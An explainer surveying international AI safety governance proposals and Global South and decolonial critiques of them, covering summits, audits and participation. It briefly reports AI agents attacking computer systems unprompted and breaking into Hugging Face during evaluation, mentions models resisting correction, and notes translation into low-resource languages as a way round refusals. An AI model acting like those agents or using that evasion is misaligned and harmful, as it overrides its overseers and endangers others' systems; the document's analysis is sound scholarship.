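# Global South and decolonial critiques of international AI safety coordination

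## What has been proposed, and what do the critics object to?

International AI safety coordination is the effort to limit, test or jointly run the development of advanced artificial intelligence under rules that several states or companies share. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) records that between April and July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, the BRICS governments (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and the UN Secretary-General all called for some kind of international governance. Draft treaties, blueprints for new agencies and a series of summits followed. Most of the detailed blueprints come from researchers and companies in the United States and Britain.

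The dispute is partly about where these proposals came from. Critics from the Global South (the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) object that wealthy states and firms would run the arrangements and that the rules would hold back countries that adopt the technology later. Decolonial scholars, who look for patterns of colonial rule that survive in today's knowledge, trade and institutions, make a related and often broader case. Others, many also from the Global South, reply that the countries least able to defend themselves have the most to gain from common rules.

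### Frontier AI and the reasons for limiting it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For regulation, Trager and colleagues add that the model must have "capabilities sufficient to pose risks to public safety", so a new and impressive model could fall outside the rules if it posed no such risk.

Developers make such a model by training it. They run large amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the output. The specialised chips and data centres that do this work are called compute. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP used in training is the usual measure of a model's scale. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP (4 trillion trillion)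 to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Regulators like to target compute because frontier training needs thousands of chips, which are physical objects and so easier to find than data and code, which are easily copied. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, give this as the reason for building a regime on chips, but concede that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. A fixed compute ceiling therefore allows a stronger model each year. Holding capability constant means repeatedly lowering the ceiling, which subjects smaller and smaller users to the limit.

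One reason given for limiting AI development is the worry that companies and governments will cut corners on safety if they fear being overtaken. A cautious developer that stops alone gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Coordination is appealing because each party might accept a limit only if it also applied to its rivals.

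A second worry is that misuse easily crosses borders. Trager and colleagues point out that someone could release an AI-designed biological or chemical agent far from where it was designed, and that AI-written propaganda and fraudulent messages can reach people in any country. A country's own strict laws give it limited protection against a model built under lax laws elsewhere.

Loss of control is harder to picture. A model's behaviour emerges from training, and Scher and colleagues stress that engineers cannot set its goals by editing the weights by hand. A system could therefore end up pursuing aims its makers never intended, and a sufficiently capable one might resist correction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cites an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without being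 asked to. The damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

Specialists disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would turn out extremely badly, for instance in human extinction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of both the misuse risk and the control risk depends heavily on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Nearly every plan therefore targets the few organisations that build frontier systems and the supply of chips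 they need.

### The families of proposals

The best-known proposal is an international inspection agency. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Projects below the threshold, including open-source ones, would not need licences or audits. They also proposed that the agency focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say.

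*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023) describes a milder body that would set standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor whether they had. It mentions inspections of large data centres only as a "more intrusive" measure that some observers have asked about. According to the paper, future regulations might limit access to powerful AI in jurisdictions with inadequate governance, so helping poorer countries implement the standards would also help them gain access. Nuclear precedents have stayed prominent in this literature, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that the "IAEA for AI" idea has drawn heavy scrutiny and that several authors prefer hybrids of different institutions.

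Some proposals call for a joint research laboratory rather than an agency with policing powers. The model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, which let governments pool money for machines that none could afford alone. Chatham House, the London policy institute, lists the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Holger Hoos and Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, among those who want an equivalent for AI. In Chatham House's version, the laboratory would run its own data centres, study the safety of frontier models and negotiate access to private companies' models, but it would have no authority to stop anyone from building anything. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, lists open questions about the laboratory's purpose, form (one site, a distributed network or just a funding scheme) and membership. The think tank CFG proposes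 a specifically European version, which would be open to partnerships with "like-minded" countries outside the EU and would share its benefits among the participating governments and businesses.

MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, also centres on a laboratory but would hold far more power than CERN. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed it in October 2023 as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would make training above a compute ceiling illegal everywhere else and would require cloud providers to block it. The proposal suggests that the United States and China could champion the consortium, with an early and credible promise that every other country could join. Signatories would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical breakthroughs. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that security might require narrow participation in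 the most advanced research, even if participation in the ban were broad.

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization modelled on the governance of civil aviation and shipping. It would certify jurisdictions rather than individual firms, by checking that each country's regulator enforced agreed minimum standards. Certified states would enforce the system through trade, by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those states. The organisation might make such bans a condition of certification, so that members could not quietly decline to enforce the rules against outsiders. Its board would include states with and without frontier AI industries, and Trager and colleagues suggest that it could monitor firms on behalf of governments that lack the staff. They accept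 that a small group of states may have to start first and admit others over time.

Other proposals would cap training by treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) is an early draft that draws partly on the principles of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed text is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. Their agreement, published in November 2025, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, gather AI chips into monitored facilities and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. An Executive Council, at first consisting of the United States and China, would govern it. Other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development"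 might join later, but Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that the parties can amend the agreement quickly. They say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and propose to build up to it in stages.

How such a treaty would end has received much less attention, though it may matter as much as the ceiling to a country hoping to build frontier AI one day. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms-control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The paper's working case is an agreement between the NATO states and China, who would press others to sign. Finke chose this as a pessimistic assumption and expects wider membership, but the assumed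 agreement has no African, Latin American or South Asian signatory.

Summits have produced pledges instead of institutions. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea co-hosted the next in Seoul, where frontier companies made voluntary safety commitments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes these commitments as industry self-regulation, which customers, investors and concern for reputation may encourage but no law requires. National AI safety institutes grew out of the same process. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore recounts that by 2025 the organisers had replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title, and that many attendees thought the event was closer to a trade show. His *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) describes the international response as a whole as fragmented, unevenly representative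 and overwhelmingly non-binding. Critics also strongly question which governments were invited and who signed.

The newest proposals are for a coordinated slowdown, in which leading developers or states agree to advance more slowly or halt for a time. The idea dates back at least to 2023 and gained support in September 2026, when Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk also said that development should slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A slowdown need not create a new body, and its effect would depend on what the parties agreed to and could verify.

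### Treaties and export controls

Critics often attack treaties and export controls together, and the two can hurt the same country in the same way, but only treaties require the consent of the states they bind. Those states negotiate the terms, can demand that rivals bear equal burdens, and usually keep some right to leave. An export control is one state's rule about what foreign buyers may receive, such as the US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The buyer has no vote on the rule and no right to inspect the seller's laboratories, and the rule doesn't limit which models the state imposing it may train.

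The distinction between a treaty and an export control blurs because many of the treaty proposals use export controls against outsiders. Under MAGIC, members would withhold AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from non-signatories and from signatories that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues direct their non-proliferation measures mainly at non-members, starting with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by economic sanctions. Their draft also leaves room for stronger measures to disrupt a project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) combines treaty and export control most clearly. Its Secure Chips Agreement would build on existing chip controls by barring states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. For a state that does not qualify, the agreement would be an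 embargo. A critic who calls such a treaty an export control by another name therefore has a point, although the state does have a published route to certification.

Critics of export controls can still support a treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, condemns export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. It calls instead for an authoritative global safety system centred on the United Nations, which sounds binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the work, also co-wrote the certification scheme by Trager and colleagues, which includes an optional ban on chip sales.

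### The critics' claims and the reply

Some critics avoid the term "Global South". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, instead write "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities. The two terms cover largely the same places, but "Global Majority" emphasises that most of the world's people live there. China doesn't fit neatly under either term, and Okolo and Raji treat it as an exception because its companies and laboratories already hold much of the computing power and expertise that other countries in the group lack.

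The objections vary a good deal in tone and ambition, but four claims recur.

1. A small number of rich states and companies write the rules, and most of the countries that would have to live under them have little or no say.
2. The proposals rest on a narrow idea of risk, built around extinction, weapons and runaway systems, which leaves out the harms that people in poorer countries already face from AI.
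3. Limits on chips and models restrict access to technology that poorer countries need, and so deepen their dependence on foreign suppliers.
4. Rules adopted while a few countries lead would freeze the present hierarchy, because latecomers (countries that do not build frontier AI now and may want to later) could never catch up lawfully.

On exclusion, Chesterman argues that much writing on global AI governance discusses what "we" should do, and that this wording hides the differences between states, international bodies and companies with very unequal power. Proponents have conceded some of this. Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that everyone has a stake in AI governance but "presently not all have meaningful representation and input".

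The African Union raised similar concerns about risk in its continental AI strategy of July 2024. As Okolo and Raji summarise it, the strategy lists environmental damage (electronic waste, carbon emissions, data centres that threaten water supplies); discrimination and failures of data protection; structural harms such as unemployment and unequal access to AI; and dangers to African values, including the erosion of indigenous knowledge. OpenAI's proposed agency, which was meant to focus on existential risk, would address almost none of these.

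Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the access argument from inside a Brazilian public administration. Most countries lack the chips to train a frontier model, but they can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run, and adapt a smaller version on ordinary servers. Gomes argues that if those models are restricted as well as the chips, these countries must either send national data to a foreign cloud provider or go without.

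Okolo and Raji describe a loop behind the frozen hierarchy. Countries and companies with more resources extend their technical lead, which gives them more influence over standards and institutions, and that influence protects their lead. A cap on training would be added to a system that, by their account, already favours whoever is ahead.

Supporters of coordination counter that it protects the most exposed states above all. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that developing countries struggle to rein in powerful technology companies on their own and are likely to suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous systems, so joining a common body would give them influence they now lack. Trager and colleagues expect every state to gain, since each could protect itself from AI's harms and keep its access to an international market, and poorer states could borrow monitoring capacity they could not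 afford to build. Although the World Internet Conference is hostile to export controls, it shares the premise that the risks cross borders, that no single country's rules can contain them, and that no nation can expect to remain unaffected.

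## What do decolonial critics say is wrong with the idea of AI safety itself?

Decolonial critics hold that safety proposals overlook present harms because a small part of the world has long had the standing to decide what counts as knowledge, including knowledge of what is dangerous. Their criticism therefore goes beyond asking for present harms to be added to the list of risks.

### Coloniality, from Quijano to AI

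The idea of coloniality comes from Latin American social theory. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007) distinguishes it from colonialism, the formal rule of Europeans over other societies, most of which independence movements ended. Coloniality is the ranking of peoples that developed under that rule and outlasted it. Colonisers classified the people they conquered by race, and race largely determined who worked for wages and who worked as a serf or a slave. As evidence that the ranking survives, Quijano notes that the world's exploited majority still consists mostly of the populations that colonisers placed at the bottom.

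The colonisers also suppressed local ways of producing knowledge, and later taught their own selectively to people they wanted to draw into their institutions. European learning then became attractive because it gave access to power. In Quijano's account, Europeans came to see themselves as the people who know and everyone else as objects of study. Anthropologists, for example, studied other cultures but almost never Western ones.

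Quijano also argues that Enlightenment Europe either left non-Western peoples out of the category of "humanity" or included them only formally, with no practical effect. Treating one region's outlook as reason itself imposes, in Quijano's phrase, "a provincialism as universalism". But Quijano thinks exchange between cultures, once free of coloniality, could support a rationality with a legitimate claim to some universality. By that standard, people from everywhere could reach a common view of AI risk, provided their exchange was free in this sense.

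Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, brought the concept to machine learning. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, a leading AI company, so the critique came partly from inside the industry. What they call algorithmic oppression is the use of automated systems in ways that keep one group below another, as when police forces base crime predictions on records of discriminatory policing. Algorithmic exploitation is the industry's use of people with little legal protection. Firms pay workers in poorer countries very low rates to label training data, and some try out unfinished systems where the law is weak. One example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy based in Britain, which worked on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election partly because data protection was weaker there. (Mohamed and colleagues add that the firm meant to use the tools later in American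 and British elections. That fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted after the 2016 campaigns that made the firm notorious.)

Their last category, algorithmic dispossession, covers policies that concentrate power or assets in a few hands. Their example is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they did not see their interests reflected in it.

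The paper discusses AI safety itself only briefly, and its criticism is fairly mild. The Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of ethical guidelines, concentrated on autonomous weapons and on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Mohamed and colleagues call both "critical issues", but object that the drafters did not recognise that security risks reach conflict zones in developing countries first, and did not ask whose values the principles represented.

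Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, applied the analysis to governance. People in the Global South label data and supply minerals for the AI industry, and companies test early products where they live, yet policy discussions tend to treat them as recipients. Organisers of "expert" consultations leave out data labellers as unskilled and often ask civil society groups to contribute unpaid. Png uses a term from development studies, the "paradox of participation", to describe institutions inviting more Southern delegates while the same people keep control of the money, the agenda and the decisions.

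Png proposes other roles for Southern governments and groups. They would challenge rules that exclude them, act as recognised experts on how harms work locally, and offer alternative forms of governance, such as coalitions of Southern states or budgets that citizens help to set. Png does not assume that a government speaks for its people. For example, when Kenya introduced a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the government to court over privacy and discrimination.

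### From colonial knowledge to existential risk

None of these authors wrote mainly about human extinction, but their ideas combine into an argument about it.

Decolonial critics first object to who defines the dangers. Png reports that 58% of AI policy and governance frameworks come from Europe and North America, and 1.4% from Africa. People tend to study the dangers they can imagine happening to themselves. A researcher at a well-funded laboratory in San Francisco is unlikely to lose a welfare payment to a faulty algorithm, and may well work beside people who worry about runaway AI. On this view, the order of priorities reflects the researchers' own circumstances, even if they are all sincere.

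Critics also question the appeal to "humanity". They argue that preventing extinction is less impartial than it looks, because people who would all die in an extinction may be very unequally exposed to the harms that come before it. Mohamed and colleagues ask why Cambridge Analytica's interference became an international scandal only once it affected Western democracies. Kenyan voters counted among the potential victims of AI all along, but harm to them did not cause an international scandal. This is close to the formal inclusion Quijano described.

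A definition of safety built around what a model can do leaves out problems that Png lists as neglected, including the pay and conditions of data labellers, the mining of minerals for chips, the water and fuel that data centres use, and dependence on foreign infrastructure. No test of a finished model could detect these problems, because they arise in the supply chain or in the terms of trade.

The last step of the critics' argument is that presenting AI safety as a concern of all humanity can serve the interests of AI companies. Someone who claims to speak for everyone doesn't seem to need anyone's consent and has no obvious opponent to bargain with. If the danger is a technical property of frontier models, the companies that build those models also become the leading authorities on it. They can then help write rules in humanity's name that also preserve their own position. This part of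 the argument is the easiest to overstate, because an opportunity for self-interest doesn't prove a motive. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency would have put its own largest projects under inspection.

### The charge since 2024

More recent critics have written about particular institutions. In *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* (August 2024), Shamira Ahmed, then a fellow at the European University Institute, compared Western AI policy to aid projects in which outsiders cast themselves as rescuers. Ahmed argues that Western governments and experts export their own rules as "golden standards", and that countries that copy these rules come to rely on foreign advice instead of building their own expertise. Some of Ahmed's harshest criticism is of South Africa, where, Ahmed says, members of a privileged minority present themselves abroad as the voice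 of Africans, with generous funding from donors who find them agreeable.

If Ahmed is right, counting African delegates at a summit will not show whether most Africans had a say. But the essay names no spokesperson and documents no case, so readers cannot check how common the pattern is. It also covers AI governance in general and does not discuss catastrophic risk.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, addressed the definition of AI safety in a series of commentaries on Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. In the introduction, *A new writing series*, Chinasa Okolo (2025) argued that debate had concentrated on "speculative existential risks" at the expense of present harms. Okolo also criticized several popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because they assume knowledge of American law, politics and culture. Okolo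 suggested adding the West African school-leaving certificate, Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

The contributors wanted different things, judging by Okolo's previews of their pieces. Ben Kereopa-Yorke challenged the idea of AI safety itself. He saw colonial misconceptions in how people discuss AI safety in Oceania and proposed new frameworks based on environmental justice and digital sovereignty. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon instead wanted Southeast Asia to take a larger part in the existing safety effort, with tests in local languages and more trained staff.

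In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) argues that the agenda overlooks deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system on a particular population. For example, a lender's credit score may shut out informal workers who have no payslips, or a welfare office may automate its decisions and offer no appeal. Orembo, who works at the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes these from model risks, such as deception or help with building weapons. She calls concerns about frontier models "legitimate", but argues that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a new country, because the institutions and people around it have changed.

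Much of this criticism concerns the conditions that people who write safety rules take for granted. A transparency report is useful where journalists read it, a regulator can act on it and a court will hear the case. Where the press, regulators and courts are weak, Orembo says, the same report may achieve nothing. Orembo also cites the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel found that machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in medical instructions. Frontier evaluations rarely catch such errors because testers seldom include the languages concerned.

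### What audits and language tests have found

Much harm of this kind may go unexamined. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for audits and assessments that outsiders had published over the past decade on AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty, or roughly ten to fifteen on the strictest definition, and no fully published audit for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

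Those two numbers can't be used to calculate an audit rate, because the audits cover more regions than the 234 algorithms do, some of them concern commercial face- and speech-recognition products, and nobody has established how many of the 234 are still running. The authors also have a stake in the answer, since they write for Eticas, an auditing organisation whose work makes up the largest share of the record, and they recommend that funders require more audits. Even allowing generously for missed cases, though, very few systems have had an outside check.

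Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government uses to score 3.9 million children for risk, based on 280 variables from sources such as census, school and criminal records. The score predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, although officials describe it as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The developers tested five possible targets and chose the one the model predicted best. The model may therefore rate a child as low risk because the agency has never noticed them.

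The developers' headline accuracy figure was 0.94 out of 1, which measures how well the model ranks children across all possible cut-offs. The figure is high partly because separation is rare, at about 3 in every 1,000 children. At the cut-off in use, the model detected 73% of the children who were later separated. Since the system flags the top 5%, these figures imply that it flags about 50 of every 1,000 children, including roughly two of the three who will be separated. The developers had left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still received higher scores than others. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the training data contained none. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned the report never released it.

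A 2021 audit by Eticas examined Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Eticas analysed 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the alerts for men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those for women. The system also missed deteriorating women in that age group disproportionately often. Data from one hospital is limited evidence about software used at 40 centres, but the finding is specific enough for doctors to act on.

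These cases support Orembo's distinction between model and deployment, but they also complicate the colonial reading. A national ministry used the child-welfare model on its own citizens, with help from an academic centre on another continent. Giving that ministry a seat at an international safety summit would not have protected the children it scored, and a cap on frontier training would not have applied to a statistical model of this kind.

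Language failures, by contrast, affect the general-purpose models that safety researchers do test. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes what the UN's scientific panel concluded in November 2026. Models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can get around the safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages, which have little digital text for developers to train and test on. The brief supports the direction of the critics' claim but doesn't give the size of either gap. The panel recommends developing test sets with native speakers, which would let each country measure the gap for itself.

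Poor testing in low-resource languages harms their speakers now and also leaves a gap in the defences against catastrophic misuse. Someone in London who wants dangerous instructions can translate the request into a language where the model is less likely to refuse, then translate the answer back.

### A biased origin and a real danger

Even if the critics are right that a narrow group of people drew up the list of risks, those risks could still be real. Cardiologists from one country might neglect malaria and still be correct about heart disease. Mohamed and colleagues accept that frontier risks deserve attention, as does Orembo, and several other Southern authors defend that attention at length.

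Events have also made it harder to call loss of control over AI "speculative". In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded that the three conditions researchers had long warned about were all present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but its concern is hard to dismiss as a Californian preoccupation because its members come from every region.

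A determined critic could still dismiss Southern scientists' worries about runaway AI as a product of their funding or training. Quijano wrote that colonisers drew some of the colonised into their institutions, and Ahmed suspects prominent African spokespeople of serving their donors. But if critics applied this reasoning to every Southern scientist who worries about runaway AI, the decolonial charge would be impossible to refute, because agreement from the South would count as further proof of capture. To avoid that, critics have to show that funding or training distorted a particular person's judgement.

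Origins matter more where evidence is thin and people rely on expert opinion. The 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cited on the chance of disaster drew its respondents from leading AI conferences. According to Okolo, African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of the publications at AI conferences. The survey therefore gives almost no evidence of what African specialists think, and they might be more or less worried than the respondents. Critics can fairly say that nobody should present the result as the judgement of the world's experts.

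Some remedies would address both kinds of concern. The UN panel points to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, which are already used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. An international reporting system could cover a mistranslated prescription as well as an escaped agent. Giving inspectors a legal right to examine a frontier company would set a precedent for examining a ministry's risk score. The panel also addresses both kinds of concern in its own work. Its preliminary report, as described in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), covers human rights, education and the economy as well as security, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned of catastrophic harm at the launch. The November brief, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), advises countries to build local expertise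 and smaller systems while effective guardrails for frontier models are put in place.

The overlap is only partial. Testing whether a model will help to make a pathogen takes biologists and access to the model, while checking whether a welfare algorithm cuts off the wrong families takes records of what happened to those families. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that hardly anyone collects such records. A government could pay for pathogen tests for years without learning anything about wrongful welfare cutoffs.

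### Limited time, money and mandates

Decolonial critics reply that an institution can care about everything in principle, but meetings have limited time and agencies have limited mandates. Orembo describes this happening at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The organisers framed the safety session around making national rules compatible, so delegates discussed that instead of what safety should cover, and the narrower definition stayed in place without anyone having to defend it.

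Mandates have the same effect, and it lasts longer. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023 have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff each, and that their job is to study frontier models. The institutes have no duty to monitor systems already in use. Other bodies in the North provide some of that scrutiny, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that much of the Global South has no such bodies.

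The argument about money is weaker. The institutes' network has eleven members, so at that average their combined budget is around $110 million, and closing them all would not oblige anyone to spend the savings on audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves hold the funders of AI in development projects mainly responsible. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million that goes to these projects each year, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Southern governments have made similar choices. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 and gives less than 0.5% of it to oversight.

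Safety certificates pose a more direct problem than competition for funds. Orembo worries that systems certified as safe in one part of the world will go on causing preventable harm in another. A country that cannot test imported AI has to trust someone else's judgment, and a certificate that says "safe" doesn't show what the testers examined. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed could have this problem unless its minimum standards covered deployment. A hospital in Kampala might buy a model from a fully certified country without knowing whether the model's medical advice is sound in Luganda.

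## Who has been in the room when the rules were discussed?

Exclusion is the easiest of the critics' claims to check, because international declarations come with lists of signatories. The best-known count appears in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. The group checked which of the UN's 193 member states had endorsed each of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven states had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

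### What the figure of 118 measures

All 29 states in the UN's Western group and 22 of the 23 in the Eastern European group had joined at least one initiative, compared with 8 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 10 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 6 of 54 in Africa.

The advisory body's sample included two sets of AI principles from 2019, one from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) and one from the G20. The other five items were the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

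The finding about the seven states is barely informative, because only G7 members can sign a G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have joined everything on the list. The count of 118 uninvolved countries is more informative, but it also depends on which texts the advisory body sampled. The G20 principles draw on the OECD's, so the body partly counted one text twice. It left out regional agreements, so a country active only in its own region counted as uninvolved. It also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Almost every country belongs to UNESCO and the General Assembly, so including any of these three texts would have cut the number of uninvolved countries to nearly zero.

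The 118 countries are therefore those missing from forums open only to members or invitees. Measuring this is still reasonable, since governments held most of their early discussions of frontier AI in such forums. But only the two summits and the G7 statement dealt mainly with the most advanced systems, while the OECD and G20 principles cover AI in general.

Countries with an AI industry were far more likely to take part. In slides presenting its findings, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted that nine of the world's top 60 AI nations were among the 118 countries that had joined no initiative. The other 51 had each joined at least one, so only about two dozen of the remaining 130 or so countries had taken part.

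### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain kept the first summit small, and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 lists 28 states and the European Union. China, India, Brazil and Indonesia signed, along with three African countries: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In Seoul the following May, 27 states and the EU signed the ministerial statement, but China did not. About 60 countries signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, though the United States and Britain declined to sign.

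The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South. Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish describe it in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries. More than a hundred countries and international organisations sent delegations. Ninety-two countries had signed the declaration by March, more than three times as many as signed at Bletchley and just under half the UN's membership.

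Many Southern governments missed the meetings held before the Paris summit. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written ahead of Paris by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, most of them young campaigners from Africa and Asia, suggested several possible reasons. The hosts may not have invited these governments, the governments may have lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda may have offered them little. The paper did not establish which reason mattered most. The difference is important because an invitation does not help a ministry that has nobody to send. The paper proposed that organisers consult the absent governments after each summit and ask them for agenda items for the next.

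The agenda changed as the guest list grew. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. Leaders in Seoul declared themselves for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, France hosted an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit. The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes:

- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
- access for social empowerment
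- human capital
- resilient and efficient systems

Safety in the Bletchley sense falls mainly under one of them. In New Delhi, frontier companies also voluntarily committed to improving understanding of how people use AI and to strengthening testing across languages and local settings. The second commitment responds directly to the complaint that safety testers neglect most of the world's languages.

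The South Centre paper presents all this as welcome proof that a summit can put developing countries' concerns at its centre. It also describes the declaration's language as aspirational, and companies are to report their progress through a voluntary scheme. Safety did lose ground on the agenda each time participation widened, as people worried about catastrophic risk could point out, but it is hard to blame Southern governments for this. The shift was under way in Seoul and Paris, before any of them had hosted a summit, and the two governments that refused the Paris text were both rich. No binding rules were lost in the change, since Bletchley and Seoul had produced only pledges.

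Technical testing stayed with a much smaller group. As the World Internet Conference recounts, the United States promoted the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African founder, and none came from Latin America or South Asia. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from this title too. It now has eleven members. Membership may matter more than signing a summit declaration, because members compare methods for testing frontier models and can shape what counts as a good test.

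### Two calls in the autumn of 2026

After the AI break-ins of summer 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland gathered support for a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

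The Finnish list has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. The table sorts those countries, and the six that signed a later declaration in Paris, by World Bank income group as of July 2025.

| Income group | Call for Control (21 September) | Paris Call (9 November) |
|---|---|---|
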